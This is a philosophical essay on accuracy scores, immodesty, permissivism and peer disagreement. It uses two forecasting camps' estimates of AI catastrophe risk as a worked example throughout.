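Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971, but thought λ = 0 would still be the only immodest value for someone with no evidence. In his reply, he credits Spielman with proving that, after the correction, every λ is immodest on any evidence. He also uses a stricter definition there: an immodest method must rate itself above every rival, whereas in 1971 a tie was enough.

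Lewis wrote in 1971 that if every method turned out to be immodest, requiring immodesty wouldn't help anybody choose between them. The requirement could still be correct, since a method that rated a rival above itself would still be hard to trust.

### Choosing a score that everyone passes

Later philosophers took up Lewis's idea of blaming the measure. Joyce's 2009 paper *Accuracy and Coherence* revisits an argument he made in 1998. He had listed conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet, and tried to show that every measure meeting them favors coherence, as squared error does. One condition was that moving every credence closer to the truth always improves the score. Another was that the score depends only on the distances between credences and the truth.

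A third condition, convexity, requires an even compromise between two people's credences to be more accurate than the two people are on average. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not. A compromise between the two camps' closing medians would be 10.06 percent. If a catastrophe happened, the compromise's squared error would be 0.809, while the camps' errors would average 0.819. If none happened, the figures would be 0.010 and 0.020. So somebody who picked a camp by tossing a coin would do worse on average than somebody who split the difference, whether or not a catastrophe happened.

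The philosopher Patrick Maher defended absolute error as a natural measure and rejected convexity. He and Allan Gibbard also objected to a strong symmetry condition in Joyce's list, and Gibbard denied that only distance from the truth should count. By 2009 Joyce had accepted that some of his conditions were poorly justified and stronger than he needed, and he treated convexity as optional.

Lewis used immodesty to test methods, and Joyce's 2009 argument for strictly proper scores uses it to test scores. Joyce compares a person who expects other credences to be more accurate than her own to somebody who says "it's raining, but I don't believe it is". A score fails the test if it would lead a person with clearly rational credences to expect other credences to be more accurate.

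Joyce applies this to scores that raise the distance between a credence and the truth to some power z. Absolute error has z = 1 and squared error has z = 2. For any power above 1, a person with credence b expects the best score from a credence q such that

q/(1 − q) = (b/(1 − b))^(1/(z − 1)).

For the closing medians of the two camps, this gives the following results:

| Power z | Best credence as expected at 20% | Best credence as expected at 0.12% |
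|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 0.00014% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.35% |

When error is raised to a power between 1 and 2, a person expects a credence more extreme than her own to be the most accurate, and when the power is above 2, she expects one closer to one half to be. If accuracy is measured by cubed error, the median skeptic would expect a number 28 times as high as her own to be the most accurate. Squared error is the only one of these scores that is strictly proper.

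This is a good argument against the other powers for anyone who thinks that a credence like 20 percent can be rational. But it also means that every coherent person passes Lewis's test, so the test can't rule any of them out. The fortune teller's crystal ball could have shown her the answer no, whereas a coherent member of either camp who uses a strictly proper score must expect their own probabilities to be the most accurate. That expectation is therefore even weaker evidence than the crystal ball's yes.

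### Truth and usefulness

A person who cares only about truth wants high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods. All the scores in the table reward this, but so does absolute error, which isn't strictly proper. Gibbard therefore argued in 2008 that caring about truth alone isn't enough to single out strictly proper scores. He found a better reason for them in the fact that we use credences to guide action. Levinstein later gave the same kind of reason, by averaging losses over many possible decisions.

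On this view, the choice between proper scores depends on which decisions matter. Suppose a government is considering precautions that would each prevent an AI catastrophe, at a cost of some fraction x of the harm. A precaution is worth taking for anyone whose credence in catastrophe is above x. The formulas Joyce gives for common scores imply that squared error weights decisions equally at every value of x. The log score weights them in proportion to 1/[x(1 − x)], so it counts a decision at x = 1 percent about 25 times as heavily as one at 50 percent.

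The camps' medians lead to different choices only about precautions that cost between 0.12 and 20 percent of the harm. Within that range, an outsider who puts the risk at 7 percent would agree with the concerned camp about precautions that cost less than 7 percent of the harm, and with the skeptics about those that cost more. This helps to explain why she ranks the camps differently under the two scores. If most of the available precautions in this range cost less than 7 percent, she has a reason to prefer the log score and to expect the concerned camp's median to guide her choices better. But that reason depends on which precautions are available, and is not new evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

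### Credences that aren't single numbers

All of this assumes that a person's view of AI risk fits into one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that it fits badly. Probability works well for a random process that people understand, but the main uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

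Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. She might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. But she knows of only one star among six sides, so the strength of her evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so Plausibility, the share that her evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects her ignorance. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

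The answers to the extra questions can change the combined estimate a lot. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the remaining 85 and 80 percent, Lohn's method of combining their estimates gives a Belief of 32 percent and a Plausibility of 100 percent. If they regard the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on how he handles the conflict between them.

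He also shows that the two camps in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief at the start, when their medians were 25 and 0.10 percent. They could both give a weight of 0.05 percent to the evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics would give 49.95 percent to the evidence against it and 50 percent to ignorance, while the concerned camp would give 0.15 percent to the evidence against it and 99.8 percent to ignorance. The camps would agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they know.

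Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and thinks that the camps' stated reasons point to different levels of Belief. The example also depends on how he converts the weights into probabilities. He divides the weight of the evidence for catastrophe by the total weight of the evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 50 percent for the concerned camp's weights and 25 percent for the skeptics'.

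A more common way to represent thin evidence is an imprecise credence, which is a set of numbers, usually a range. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give the example of an urn with ten balls. Three are red, and you know nothing about the colors of the other seven. The chance of drawing red is at least 0.3, but nothing you know favors any particular number between 0.3 and 1. Joyce, among others, thinks such evidence calls for a range.

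But Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize the proof slightly and add that the result covers Dempster–Shafer functions, which underlie Lohn's Belief and Plausibility.

The obstacle is roughly that ranges have two dimensions, while their scores can vary along only one. For a single proposition, every credence has two scores, one if the proposition is true and one if it is false. If a rival credence did at least as well as yours in both cases, you couldn't expect yours to be strictly better. So whenever one credence beats another in one case, it has to lose in the other, which means that all the pairs of scores must lie along a single curve. Precise credences can fit on a curve because each takes only one number to specify, but a range takes two, its lower and upper ends.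 No continuous measure can fit all the ranges onto a curve without giving two of them the same scores.

Joyce responds to this theorem by giving up the assumption that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise credence. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead recommend "mild immodesty", which requires a rational person to regard her own credences as rational, but not as the only rational ones. They point out that Joyce's argument about self-undermining credences supports nothing stronger, because someone who thinks another view would be just as accurate as hers has no reason to abandon her own. Lewis's 1971 definition was similarly mild, since it allowed ties.

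Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler make mild immodesty attractive with an example of two people who have almost the same credence. Jules has a credence of 0.9 in rain and Jim has 0.901. By squared error, Jules must expect Jim's credence to do worse by one part in a million. It seems odd that Jules must draw such a fine distinction to be rational when both have only rough weather data. But Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also note that even strict immodesty doesn't imply uniqueness, the view that the same evidence allows only one rational credence. Jules can't rationally keep 0.9 while expecting 0.901 to be more accurate, but Jim's 0.901 may still be a rational response to the same data.

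Mild immodesty has a drawback. Given some further plausible conditions, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that any accuracy measure that satisfies it must score each range exactly as it scores some single credence within that range, such as the midpoint. If the midpoint is used, somebody whose range for catastrophe is 0 to 40 percent always gets the same score as somebody at 20 percent, even though the range includes the skeptics' 0.12 percent. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the reason for having a range is the quality of the evidence, not accuracy. Lohn also says that he wants to move beyond probability mainly to understand and communicate risk better, not to be more accurate. So if the camps replaced their numbers with ranges, neither would have to expect to be strictly more accurate than the other, but the ranges wouldn't help an outsider decide which camp was right.

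### Rivals with opinions on other questions

The usual results about immodesty also assume that everyone has credences in the same propositions. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, asks what happens when a rival may have opinions about more or fewer propositions. The question matters because a person might suspect that some of her concepts are defective and that she would do better with no opinions that involve them.

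If accuracy is measured by total squared error, members of both camps should, strangely, expect to be less accurate than a person who has never thought about AI risk and whose only opinion is that something or other will happen. She is certain of this and can't be wrong, so her error is zero. Somebody at 20 percent has credences of 0.2 in catastrophe and 0.8 in no catastrophe, and expects a total error of 0.32 from the two. Averaging the error per proposition doesn't help, because hers is still zero.

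Other scores avoid this result. Under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, a person always expects to do worse if she drops some of her opinions. But she also expects some rival with opinions on further questions to do better than she does, even if she fills in her own missing opinions in the way least favorable to that rival. Under the log score, she expects no gain from adding opinions, but she does expect one from dropping opinions she is unsure about. Pérez Carballo proves that no continuous score makes every coherent person expect to do strictly better than all rivals, both those who hold only some of her opinions and those who have opinions on further questions.

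Participants in the 2023 study all answered the same question about catastrophe, so each camp can still expect its own number to be more accurate than the other's. That expectation isn't guaranteed for their views on AI as a whole. A safety researcher might have credences about dozens of ways an AI system could deceive its developers, while a skeptic has never formed an opinion on most of them. Whether the researcher expects her whole set of credences to be more accurate than the skeptic's then depends on how the score treats questions only one of them has considered.

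## White's pill and Horowitz's pamphlet: is a rational view more likely to be accurate?

Since every coherent person passes Lewis's test, a member of either camp might look for a better reason to trust her view. She might say that her view is rational, meaning that the evidence supports it, and that rational views tend to be more accurate than irrational ones. Permissivism weakens this argument, because if the evidence about AI makes both 20 percent and 0.12 percent rational, both camps can use it. Permissivism also makes it harder to see why someone who wants to be accurate should care about being rational.

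### The case for several rational answers

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) gives two main reasons for permissivism, one of which is that experts disagree. Paleontologists with the same fossils and journals disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to insist that some of them must be irrational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence, because they have led different lives. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every such disagreement. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a paleontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who shops a lot.

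Her other reason is that uniqueness requires implausible precision. Someone who keeps seeing ravens, all of them black, will at some point be entitled to believe that all ravens are black. If uniqueness is true, this happens at an exact number, so 28 ravens might be enough when 27 weren't. No general principle of good reasoning seems to determine that number, so defenders of uniqueness have to accept it as a brute fact.

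Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, adds a case with very little evidence. His six-year-old godson knew only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election. The boy could give each candidate a one-third chance, or he could split his confidence evenly between Joe Biden winning and losing, which would give Biden one half. Nothing he knew favored one way of dividing up the possibilities over the other.

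The evidence about AI is complex, like the paleontologists', and sparse on some of the most important questions. Teshi's two lists, one of steps toward disaster and one of conditions for survival, also divide up the possibilities in different ways. So the evidence plausibly allows more than one credence. But the range it allows might be too narrow to include both 0.12 percent and 20 percent, which is 167 times as high.

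### A pill in place of an argument

The philosopher Roger White attacked permissivism in 2005 with a thought experiment. Suppose the evidence rationally allows a person either to believe or to disbelieve some claim. She can study the evidence and make up her mind, or she can take one of two pills, picked at random. One will make her believe the claim and the other will make her disbelieve it. Studying the evidence seems more likely to lead her to the truth. But if permissivism is right, either method will give her a rational belief, so it is hard to say what she gains by studying. White concluded that the evidence can't rationally allow both answers. *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (Simpson 2017) restates the argument for pills that produce credences of 0.2 and 0.6.

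Schoenfield replies that people judge evidence by epistemic standards, which are rules for forming a belief or credence from a body of evidence. Several sets of standards can be rational, but part of having a set is expecting it to lead to the truth. If a pill changes a person's belief but not her standards, she may end up with a belief that is unjustified by her own standards. If it changes her standards too, she has no reason beforehand to expect the new ones to lead to the truth as reliably as the old. Either way, she should prefer studying the evidence to taking the pill.

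The two camps' closing medians can show how large this preference would be. Suppose one pill produces a credence of 20 percent in catastrophe, another produces 0.12 percent, and a coin toss decides which one a person gets. Someone whose standards lead her to 20 percent expects a squared error of 0.160 if she keeps that credence and 0.180 if she takes a pill. A skeptic whose standards lead him to 0.12 percent expects 0.001 if he keeps his and 0.021 if he takes a pill. Each expects taking a pill to increase the squared error by about 0.02.

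Schoenfield's reply explains why neither of them would take a pill, but it applies equally to both, so it gives nobody else a reason to side with either. She concedes that the two methods may look equally good "from some neutral standpoint". An outsider at 10.06 percent, halfway between the camps, has such a standpoint and expects the same squared error from both camps' numbers. The outsider would therefore see no difference between adopting one camp's standards and tossing the coin.

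Schoenfield thinks nobody can do better than this. A permissivist can defend atheism with the usual arguments, such as the argument from evil, but she can't show that her way of weighing them is the most reliable without relying on it. Believers in uniqueness have the same problem, because they can't show that their standards are uniquely rational without using those standards. This seems right, so the camps' inability to justify their standards from scratch doesn't count against either of them.

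### Views that depend on upbringing

Something like White's pill happens in real life. Schoenfield once told a very religious friend, whom she calls Carmen, that she would have had different beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. Carmen had already thought of this, and it troubled her deeply. Members of the AI camps could have a similar worry. A safety researcher in the concerned camp might suspect that if she had become a superforecaster instead, she would have read the same arguments about AI and put the risk at 0.1 percent.

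Schoenfield starts with an easier case. You solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to drug your coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. You should clearly become less confident, and the reason could be either that your belief may well be irrational or that it may well be false. Either way, you have to set aside your work on the problem when you judge the risk. Otherwise you could argue that your answer is correct and that you therefore can't have taken the drug.

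In Carmen's case, the two explanations lead to different conclusions. Suppose the evidence about God is permissive, and her community taught her one rational set of standards while another community would have taught her a different rational set. Then she would have ended up with a rational belief in either community, so the first explanation gives her no reason to be less confident. The second does, because if she sets her arguments aside, there is a significant chance that her belief is false.

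Schoenfield rejects the second explanation because the principle behind it would require people to lose confidence in every permissive case, even if they had no worries about their upbringing. Whenever rational people can take either side of a question, each of them has a significant chance of being wrong, judged independently of their own reasoning. But if nobody could rationally keep a belief in such a case, the case wouldn't be permissive. A permissivist therefore has to reject the principle, and Schoenfield concludes that Carmen can keep her faith.

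The argument assumes that the evidence is permissive. Schoenfield doesn't try to establish this for religion, and the safety researcher would need to establish it for AI. Someone who finds it obvious that she should worry about being wrong, and not only about being irrational, could instead keep the principle and give up permissivism. And if Schoenfield's reasons allow the researcher to stay at 20 percent, they also allow a superforecaster to stay at 0.12 percent.

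### Standards that suit the person

Simpson thinks Schoenfield only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Schoenfield holds that people regard their own standards as more accurate than other people's. Simpson argues that they have then found a fault in the other standards, so it is odd for them to keep calling those standards rational. He admits that this combination isn't contradictory, but he thinks it counts against her view.

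He illustrates the problem with a bet. Somebody has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and thinks 0.2 would also be rational. A bookmaker offers to pay her $2 for every $1 she stakes if the claim is true. She expects to gain 20 cents on the dollar by her own credence, but to lose 60 cents by the other credence she calls rational. A concerned person who accepted that the skeptics were rational would have the same problem with a precaution against AI catastrophe that cost 7 percent of the harm it prevented.

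Simpson finds it hard to see how she should choose, although he doesn't claim that the two considerations are equally strong. A permissivist can reply that she should act on the credence she has, because calling 0.2 rational doesn't commit her to using it. But she still needs some reason for having a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.2.

Simpson's solution is that different standards suit people with different abilities. He imagines the fictional detectives Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew investigating a crime with two suspects. They have the same evidence, but Mars is 70 percent confident that the first suspect did it and Drew is 30 percent confident. Mars is very good at spotting insincere witnesses, so she weighs each piece of testimony separately. Drew is bad at that but good at fitting a large mass of evidence into one story. Each has a long record of solving cases alone with her own method.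 Neither method is better in itself, so Mars can have a good reason to use hers and still regard Drew as rational.

This could be true of the AI camps as well. Superforecasters may be better at extrapolating from how slowly the world usually changes, and safety researchers may be better at following long theoretical arguments. Each group might do badly with the other's method. Unlike the detectives, neither camp has a track record on questions of this kind. But Simpson asks only that people have some good reason to think their standards suit their abilities, and members of both camps could probably give one.

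Simpson accepts that if Mars learned that Drew's record was as good as her own, both might have to move their probabilities closer together. So the evidence that would best justify Mars in calling Drew rational would also give her a reason to change her number. On this account, the camps can keep their probabilities partly because they know little about how reliable the other one is.

### An irrational number that looks better than a rational one

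While White asked how a permissivist could justify her belief, Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, asks what anybody gains by being rational. In her opening example, you are looking for a birthday present for your little brother when a stranger hands you a pamphlet for a treatment that would alter his brain so that he believes what his evidence supports. The treatment seems likely to make his beliefs more accurate, and Horowitz asks whether a permissivist can explain why.

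*How permissive is rationality?* (Pettigrew 2021) sets out Horowitz's argument that two extreme views can explain the value of rationality. If every coherent set of credences is rational, rational people are immodest and irrational people are not. If only one set is rational, a person who has it expects it to be more accurate than any other. Moderate permissivists, who think that several sets of credences are rational but that some coherent ones aren't, have difficulty explaining that value, she argues. Anyone who regards both AI camps as rational, but not the person who gives rain a 1 percent chance during a monsoon, is a moderate permissivist.

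Suppose the evidence makes only credences in rain from 0.6 to 0.8 rational. Someone whose credence is 0.8 expects a credence of 0.81 to have a squared error 0.0001 higher than her own, and a credence of 0.7 to have a squared error 0.01 higher. So she expects an irrational credence to be more accurate than a rational one.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose the evidence allows any credence in catastrophe from 0.12 to 20 percent. Somebody at 20 percent expects an unsupported 21 percent to do worse than her own number by 0.0001 and the skeptics' rational 0.12 percent to do worse by 0.0395. She would even expect an unsupported 39 percent to beat 0.12 percent, because it is slightly closer to her own number. The skeptic, for his part, expects absolute certainty that AI won't cause a catastrophe to have a smaller squared error than 20 percent. (Under the log score, with its infinite penalty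 for false certainty, he wouldn't.)

The term (q−p)² depends only on the distance between the two credences. So once a person knows someone else's credence, learning that it is rational doesn't change how accurate she expects it to be. She expects other people to be more accurate the closer their credences are to hers.

This makes the pamphlet less attractive. Suppose your probability is 20 percent and your brother's is 21 percent because of a film he saw. The treatment would give him a rational credence, but that credence is equally likely to be either camp's median. You should expect the treatment to increase his squared error by about 0.02, so at least on this question, you should prefer that he not receive it.

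### What every rational person would expect

Pettigrew accepts Horowitz's arithmetic, but thinks a moderate permissivist can still say what is wrong with irrational credences. Suppose the rational credences form a closed, convex range, which means that it includes its endpoints and has no gaps. Then for every credence outside the range, there is one inside it that every rational person expects to be more accurate. If the range is from 0.6 to 0.8 and somebody has an irrational credence of 0.9, that better alternative is 0.8:

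| Credence of the person expecting | Extra squared error expected from 0.9 | Extra squared error expected from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 |

No rational credence has this flaw, because the person who holds it expects every alternative to do worse. In the AI example, both camps would agree that 20 percent will do better than 21 percent. But someone whose credence is 20 percent expects 21 percent to do better than 0.12 percent. Pettigrew's result compares each irrational credence with the nearest rational one, so it doesn't help us rank two rational credences, such as the camps' medians.

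The result also fails if the range has gaps. Suppose two sets of standards are rational, one leading to a credence of 0.12 percent and the other to 20 percent, and no credence in between is rational. A credence of 10 percent would then be irrational, but both camps would expect it to do better than the other camp's number, and no rational credence would look better than 10 percent to both. If people's credences depend on which standards they have, as Schoenfield thinks, it isn't obvious that the range would always be free of gaps.

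Pettigrew raises a deeper objection to his own reply, which is that it is circular. The question was what is good about being rational, and the reply is that rational people expect irrational credences to do badly. He thinks the objection is powerful and applies equally to the answer Horowitz offers to believers in uniqueness.

Pettigrew isn't satisfied with the appeal to immodesty either. We may excuse arrogance in a very competent person, but in an incompetent person it is one more fault. Similarly, he thinks that expecting a bad set of credences to be the most accurate doesn't make it any better. David Lewis thought immodesty was too easy to achieve but still necessary for trust, whereas Pettigrew doubts that it is a virtue at all.

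Pettigrew prefers to say that incoherent credences are bad because some alternative is more accurate whatever happens. Everyone would count that as a flaw, but both AI camps avoid it. A moderate permissivist could add a limit on how large an error a person may risk. For example, a limit of 0.36 on squared error would allow only credences from 40 to 60 percent. This would exclude both camps, since somebody at 20 percent risks an error of 0.64 and somebody at 0.12 percent risks 0.998. Any limit loose enough to allow the skeptics' 0.12 percent would also allow every credence between that and 99.88 percent.

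### Attitudes to epistemic risk

The idea of limiting risk has a precedent in William James's 1897 essay *The Will to Believe*. James argued that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these goals conflict because anyone who believes something risks being wrong. He thought people could reasonably weigh the two goals differently.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has suggested that this could support permissivism about belief. Suppose one person gives a true belief 1 point, a false belief −2, and suspending judgment 0. She does best to believe anything with a probability above two thirds. Someone who gives a false belief −4 but otherwise scores the same way should believe only claims with a probability above four fifths. If their shared evidence makes a claim 75 percent likely, the first should believe it and the second should suspend judgment.

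Horowitz pointed out that this doesn't work for credences. If the evidence makes a claim 75 percent likely, a credence of 0.75 has the highest expected accuracy on every strictly proper score, however heavily the score penalizes large errors. Pettigrew therefore applies James's idea to the choice of prior credences, the ones a person has before any evidence. At that stage the person has no probabilities to calculate expected accuracy with, so they need another rule.

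He uses one developed by Leonid Hurwicz, which rates each option by its best and worst possible results. Let h be the weight that a person gives to the best case, so that 1−h is the weight she gives to the worst. For a credence q above one half, the squared error is (1−q)² at best and q² at worst. She should therefore choose the q that minimizes

h(1−q)² + (1−h)q².

This is the formula for expected squared error with h in place of p, so its value is lowest when q equals h. A credence of 1−h does equally well, because the best and worst cases swap. So a person who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 can start with a credence of 0.8 or 0.2. Anyone who gives it a weight of one half or less should start at one half. If many weights are rational, so are many prior credences.

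In Pettigrew's book, which uses a more general version of the rule, people then update their priors by Bayes' rule. This multiplies a person's odds by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favors a claim. In a simple model, this could produce the gap between the two AI camps. Suppose two people both give the best case a weight of 0.935, but one starts with a credence in catastrophe of 93.5 percent and the other with 6.5 percent. If they see the same evidence and agree that it favors no catastrophe by a factor of 58, the first ends up at about 20 percent and the second at about 0.12 percent.

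These two have the same attitude to risk, the same evidence, and the same view of how strong that evidence is. They differ only because they chose different starting points, which are equally good under the rule. They could have chosen by tossing a coin or taking one of White's pills. Yet each now expects the other's number to do worse than their own by 0.0395.

Pettigrew suggests that some attitudes to risk may be too extreme to be rational. Which priors this model allows depends on where the limit is. If nobody could rationally give the best case a weight above 0.9, priors would have to lie between 10 and 90 percent. Two people's odds could then differ by a factor of at most 81, even after both updated by the same factor on the same evidence. The odds for 20 percent and 0.12 percent differ by a factor of 208, so at least one of those probabilities would be irrational to hold.

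### The same question for uniqueness

Horowitz, Levinstein and others had challenged permissivists to explain why a person who wants to be accurate should want to be rational. Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, argues that believers in uniqueness will find this harder to explain than permissivists will.

Schoenfield asks you to imagine programming a robot to form accurate beliefs. The instructions have to be purely descriptive, so you can't just tell it to be rational. You also can't tell it to believe only truths, because it has to work from its inputs. You might tell it to avoid contradictions, trust experts, and match its credences to what it believes the objective chances to be. She calls beliefs that fit such instructions "rotional". If you care about accuracy, it's obvious why you would want rotional beliefs, since you chose the instructions to make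 beliefs accurate. But the instructions won't settle every question. For example, they probably won't determine whether a credence in rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day should be 0.632 or 0.633.

In Schoenfield's story, a missionary visits a village where everyone is already rotional. She offers the villagers pills that will give them the uniquely rational credences, and the chief asks whether those will be more accurate than the rotional ones they would form anyway. She can't promise that, because what is rational depends on a person's own mental states, and rational credences are sometimes very inaccurate.

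The missionary then argues that a perfectly rational person has the uniquely rational credences and, with a strictly proper score, expects them to be the most accurate. We ought to think what a perfectly rational person thinks, so we ought to expect the rational credences to be the most accurate. The chief points out that a rational person whose credence is 0.6 expects 0.6 to be the most accurate, but she can conclude that the rational credence will be the most accurate only if she is sure that 0.6 is the rational credence. The missionary admits that even a perfectly rational person may have reason to doubt this.

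Thorstad, in *Permissive metaepistemology*, explains the gap with an example. Judith is judging a weather prediction contest, and one of the anonymous entries closely matches her own forecast, so she expects it to be the most accurate. Unknown to her, it comes from Cleo, who uses a crystal ball. If somebody asks Judith whether to trust Cleo's prediction, she should say no. She expects the numbers in that entry to be accurate, but she doesn't expect a prediction to be accurate just because Cleo made it.

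The missionary would need to add the sleep-deprived forecaster's trust in what the evidence supports. She was at 0.7 and unsure whether the charts supported 0.6 or 0.8, but she expected the supported figure to be more accurate than her own, because she would have adopted it if she had known what it was. Suppose instead that she would have stayed at 0.7 either way, because she thought that what the charts supported had no bearing on whether it would rain. Then she would expect the supported figure to have a squared error of 0.22, against 0.21 for her own. She is coherent and measures accuracy by squared error in both cases, so the difference comes from whether she trusts what the charts support.

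Most people do trust their evidence in this way, which seems sensible. Schoenfield argues that this trust needs its own defense, because it doesn't follow from the choice of score. Thorstad adds that the missionary's argument would work for any property that picks out a single set of credences. If 20 percent were the gods' favorite number, people who knew this and had that credence would expect the gods' favorite number to be the most accurate, but that wouldn't be a reason to base credences on what the gods favor.

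Schoenfield doesn't claim to have refuted uniqueness. Her argument assumes that rationality depends only on a person's own mental states and that people can rationally doubt what is rational, and some philosophers would deny one of these assumptions. A defender of uniqueness could also accept as a brute fact that we should expect rational credences to be accurate.

### Whether immodesty favors either view

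Immodesty might seem to count against at least one form of permissivism. Someone with a credence of 20 percent who uses a strictly proper score must expect a credence of 0.12 percent to score worse, so it is hard to see how 0.12 percent could be rational for her. If it isn't, each person has only one rational credence given her evidence, though it may differ from person to person. Simpson's detectives are consistent with this, since each has a method that suits her and would do badly with the other's.

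But a person expects this only because she has already settled on 20 percent. Pettigrew measures accuracy with strictly proper scores, yet his rule can still leave one person with two equally good priors to choose from. Schoenfield also thinks we can choose how to talk about rationality after somebody has formed a credence. We could say that only her actual credence is now rational for her, or we could set it aside and ask which credences her general methods allow. Schoenfield prefers the second option, which leaves room for other rational credences.

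Immodesty doesn't support permissivism either. Schoenfield used it to explain why a permissivist would refuse White's pill. This answers an objection to permissivism but doesn't show that any evidence is permissive. Under a strictly proper score, believers in uniqueness also expect their own credences to be the most accurate, so that expectation can't show how many credences the evidence about AI allows.

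In *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, the summary of a talk, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. But it does affect whom we must accuse of a mistake, because under uniqueness two camps with the same evidence can't both be rational. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* considers this problem for philosophers and finds every option unattractive. It sounds absurd to say "I believe this, and my belief is a rational mistake", but it is also hard to accuse our opponents of one when they often seem as intelligent and careful as we are. A concerned person who accepts permissivism can say that the skeptics reasoned well. She will still expect their probability to score 0.0395 worse than hers, just as she would if she thought they had reasoned badly.

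## Alice and Bob: what holding firm says about the other side

The figure of 0.0395 comes from comparing two fixed numbers on the evidence a person has now. But in a real disagreement, she usually has to decide whether another person's judgment should change her own, and her immodesty doesn't determine whether it should.

### Fixed numbers and whatever Bob thinks

Suppose Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, is about to ask Bob for his figure. She trusts him enough to adopt whatever he tells her. She thinks he has an 80 percent chance of saying 10 percent and a 20 percent chance of saying 60 percent. If she had to choose a fixed number before hearing his answer, she would prefer her own, because she expects a squared error of 0.16 from 20 percent, 0.17 from 10 percent and 0.32 from 60 percent. Yet she expects Bob's answer, whichever it turns out to be, to have a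 squared error of only 0.12.

The formula for a fixed rival doesn't apply here because Bob's credence q varies with the outcome. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the error Alice expects from Bob is

p(1−p) + E[(q−p)²] − 2 Cov(q, outcome),

where E stands for her expectation. The covariance in the last term is positive if Bob tends to give higher figures when a catastrophe is coming. For a fixed number it is zero, which leaves the earlier result. In this example the second term is 0.04 and so is the covariance, so the total is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.12.

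Thorstad uses traditional philosophical terms for the distinction. Alice's expectation about 10 percent is *de re*, because it concerns that particular number, and her expectation about "Bob's figure" is *de dicto*, because it concerns whatever number fits the description. An immodest person can therefore still defer to someone else. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to a person means preferring to base any decision on that person's opinions instead of one's own. Alice can prefer Bob's opinions in this way before she knows what they are.

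Like Adam with the oak tree, Alice will expect her own probabilities to be the most accurate whether or not she adopts Bob's figure, so she needs some view about Bob to justify holding firm.

### What Alice must believe if she ignores him

Many permissivists think Alice can ignore Bob even if she regards him as perfectly rational. If the evidence allows both of their credences, his disagreement is no sign that she has made a mistake. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, accepts permissivism for the sake of argument but rejects this conclusion, because ignoring Bob commits Alice to a strange view of him.

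Levinstein considers Alice's plans before she and Bob receive the same evidence, when she doesn't yet know what either of them will think. She knows that both will respond to the evidence rationally, and that it may allow more than one rational credence. She plans to ignore Bob's credence when she learns it later. Let C be a catastrophe, A the credence Alice will reach from the evidence, and B the credence Bob will reach. The vertical bar means "given that".

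1. Alice will update by Bayes' rule, so she trusts the credence she will end up with: P(C | A = x) = x.
2. She plans to ignore Bob, so his credence must make no difference once she has her own: P(C | A = x and B = y) = x, whatever y is.
3. So given her own credence, Bob's credence and the catastrophe are independent. Independence works in both directions, so P(B = y | A = x and C) = P(B = y | A = x and not C).

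Suppose Alice ends up at 20 percent. By the third step, she must think Bob is just as likely to give a low figure whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Levinstein calls this conditional insensitivity. Alice can still think Bob's credence is a guide to the truth, but only because it tends to go up and down with hers, as if it were her own credence with noise added.

Even if Alice is a better judge than Bob, his credence can still be useful to her. Levinstein compares two independent election polls, one of 5,000 people and one of 500. Anyone who could see only one would choose the larger, but the smaller still adds information. He contrasts this with a doctor who runs a quick test for a disease and then a slower test that completely overrides it. The quick result is informative while she waits, but she can ignore it once she has the slow one. Alice has to think that her credence overrides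 Bob's in the same way.

She also can't think the same about herself. Even if she knew Bob's credence, she would still regard her own as informative, since she plans to follow it whatever his is. Nothing in the example supports this difference between them, because Bob had the same evidence, responded to it just as rationally, and chose his credence in the same way. If Alice may hold firm simply because she is rational, so may Bob, and he would then have to regard her credence as a noisy copy of his.

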